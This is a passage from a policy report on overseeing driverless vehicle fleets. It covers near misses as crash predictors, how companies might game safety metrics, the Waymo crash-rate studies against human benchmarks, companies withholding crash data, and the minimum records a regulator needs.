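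To test whether the measure predicts crashes, a researcher can fix its definition, count the events in one period, and check whether the roads, drivers or software versions with more events have more crashes per mile in the next period. There is some evidence that near misses predict crashes for human drivers. An American study filmed the drivers of about 100 cars for around a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo et al., 2010) found that drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. The sample was small, and most of the crashes were minor.

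A bad software update is much easier to detect from near misses than from crashes, because near misses are more common. Suppose a fleet normally has four crashes and 44 near misses a month, and a bad update raises both by half. Even without the update, six or more crashes would happen by chance in about one month in five, so nobody would be alarmed. Sixty-six or more near misses would happen by chance in only about one month in a thousand.

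That calculation is valid only if an update changes near misses and crashes in the same proportion, which may not be true for software. A distracted person often looks up just in time, producing a near miss, and occasionally looks up too late. Software that fails to recognise an overturned lorry may drive into it without braking, with no earlier near miss. Evidence from human drivers is therefore only a starting point. The regulator should test each measure on automated fleets, by comparing software versions or cities, and repeat the test after major updates. The safest fleets will have the fewest crashes to test the measures against. Until there are enough, a rise in near misses is a good reason to examine the recordings, but a fall is weak evidence that the vehicles have become safer.

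Companies have their own reasons to monitor their fleets for unexpected hazards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes BMW's approach, notes that developers may overlook a hazardous situation and that the vehicles themselves may change which hazards are common. It reports that BMW's Level 3 system is operating "within the expected norms". To be reassured by this, a regulator would need to know what the norms were and whether BMW set them before or after seeing the data.

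### How a company can improve its figures

Any measure that affects a company's permit gives the company a reason to improve its score instead of its driving. If hard braking means slowing at more than 0.4 g, engineers can tune the software to brake at 0.39 g. This might make the ride smoother, but it would make a collision more likely in an emergency.

Adding easy miles can also hide a safety problem in a fleet's overall near-miss rate. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses in a million miles downtown. The company then adds a million miles on quiet suburban roads, where its vehicles have 20. The overall rate falls from 100 to 60 per million miles, although the vehicles are no safer downtown.

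A regulator can make it harder for companies to tune their software to the measures by calculating the figures from company recordings under the regulator's own definitions, and by publishing them separately for each area and software version. It should also choose measures so that manipulating one is likely to worsen another. A company that suppresses hard braking will probably have more near misses, and one that programs its vehicles not to ask for help will probably have more rule violations. Checking several thresholds and announcing all of them seems better than keeping the exact threshold secret. Secrecy would make tuning harder, but companies could fairly complain that they didn't know what standard they had to meet.

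### Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers

The strongest evidence that driverless vehicles can reduce injuries comes from Waymo. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compares Waymo's crash rates through January 2025 with the rates of police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same areas. It counts every crash involving a Waymo, whoever caused it.

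Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer with other vehicles at intersections. Crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths fell by 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%, and even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024). They found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Because these were liability claims, they are better evidence of who was at fault than police reports are.

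Waymo employees wrote the first of these studies and helped write the second, which is a reason to check them. Outsiders can partly do so because Waymo publishes its mileage and NHTSA publishes data on Waymo's crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger also estimate a reduction, of 68% in police-reportable crashes. This is smaller than most of Waymo's figures, but it covers a different kind of crash.

The human benchmark is harder to get right because people do not report all their crashes to the police, whereas a driverless taxi records nearly every bump. Researchers often assume, from a NHTSA estimate, that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raise the human rate by 47% to compensate. If a study finds an 80% reduction after that adjustment, it would have found about 71% without it, so most of the reduction does not depend on the adjustment.

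A more serious limit is that these studies compare Waymo with the average driver, not with the careful and competent driver of Britain's standard. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2022) simulated 16 situations reconstructed from fatal crashes and found that Waymo's software avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard. The result depends on how well the model represents such a driver, and 16 situations is a very small sample.

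The engineer Philip Koopman argues that a company should not be able to offset negligent driving in one situation with good driving elsewhere, even if its average is good. The taxis that passed school buses had not hurt any children, so these violations would hardly have shown up in injury statistics. A regulator would still have been wrong to wait for injuries before acting.

The results also cover only one company, Waymo, on roads it chose. Regulators would need separate evidence for a competitor with different sensors, or for Waymo in a snowy city. Waymo discloses its miles voluntarily, so the public knows more about it than about companies with less to gain from disclosure.

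### Why companies keep safety data to themselves

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with crash and near-miss data at automated vehicle companies. They wanted to know why companies share so little data beyond what the law requires, even though suitable sharing tools exist.

One reason given for not sharing the data was that it is expensive to produce and reveals how a company works. Employees have to find the important moments, label what happened and prepare the recordings for training or testing. The finished dataset shows which situations the company considers dangerous and how it improves its software. Sandhaus and colleagues found that sharing was contentious even between teams in the same company.

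The other answer was that interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. That is reasonable for a better engine, but with safety it means that each company may have to discover the same danger for itself. If one company learns that its vehicles do not recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, a rival that isn't told may find out through a collision. But a company forced to give away everything it discovers has less reason to pay for the search.

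Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could add crash-prone scenes to a shared simulator without revealing the software that handles them. Universities could act as intermediaries, and public money could cover some of the cost of preparing the data. These are sensible ideas for research, but a voluntary scheme has a weakness for oversight, because a company is least likely to share the scenes that make it look worst.

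Twelve interviews can reveal motives that outsiders had missed, but not how common those motives are. The people who handle the data may also not know why senior managers or lawyers refuse to release it. Fear of lawsuits could matter more to executives than to engineers.

### The least a regulator needs

Regulators don't need a company's source code, its training labels or continuous video of every journey to judge a fleet. They need enough to calculate a rate, investigate a serious event and check that the company is counting honestly:

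| Record | What it should contain | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | Monthly miles by area, road type and software version, with and without a person supervising | Everyone |
| Crashes | Injuries, road users involved, and whether software, an occupant or a remote driver was in control | Everyone, without names or exact addresses |
| Crash recordings | Video, location, speed, what the system detected, takeover requests and remote instructions from 30 seconds before | Investigators |
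| Warning signs | Near misses and rule violations under the regulator's definitions | Regulator; totals for everyone |
| Help and obstruction | Requests, wrong answers, longest waits and blocked emergency vehicles | Regulator; totals for everyone |
| Software changes | What changed, when, and in which vehicles | Regulator |

Companies could supply the mileage figures in the first row with very little effort, since they already know how far their vehicles drive, and most of the other rows are hard to interpret without them. Britain's annual fleet assessment would need these figures too. A company might object that mileage by area reveals its business plans. Delaying publication by three months would make the figures much less useful to competitors, and the regulator could still receive them immediately.

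Recordings raise a stronger objection, because they show passengers and bystanders. Removing names does not fully protect their privacy. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied the movements of 1.5 million mobile phone users and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone who knew a little about passengers' habits could therefore identify many of them from a public list of taxi journeys. Full recordings should go only to investigators, who should delete ordinary journeys after checking them. The law should also forbid other uses, particularly advertising, which most RoAD respondents opposed.

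The rule that the vehicle keeps only the data its software flags needs an exception so that the regulator can check the company's count of near misses. Each month, the regulator could select ordinary journeys at random, obtain the full recordings and have its own staff look for near misses. It could then check whether the company had counted them. If a company leaves out one near miss in ten, checking 30 that the regulator's staff found has about a 96% chance of exposing at least one omission.
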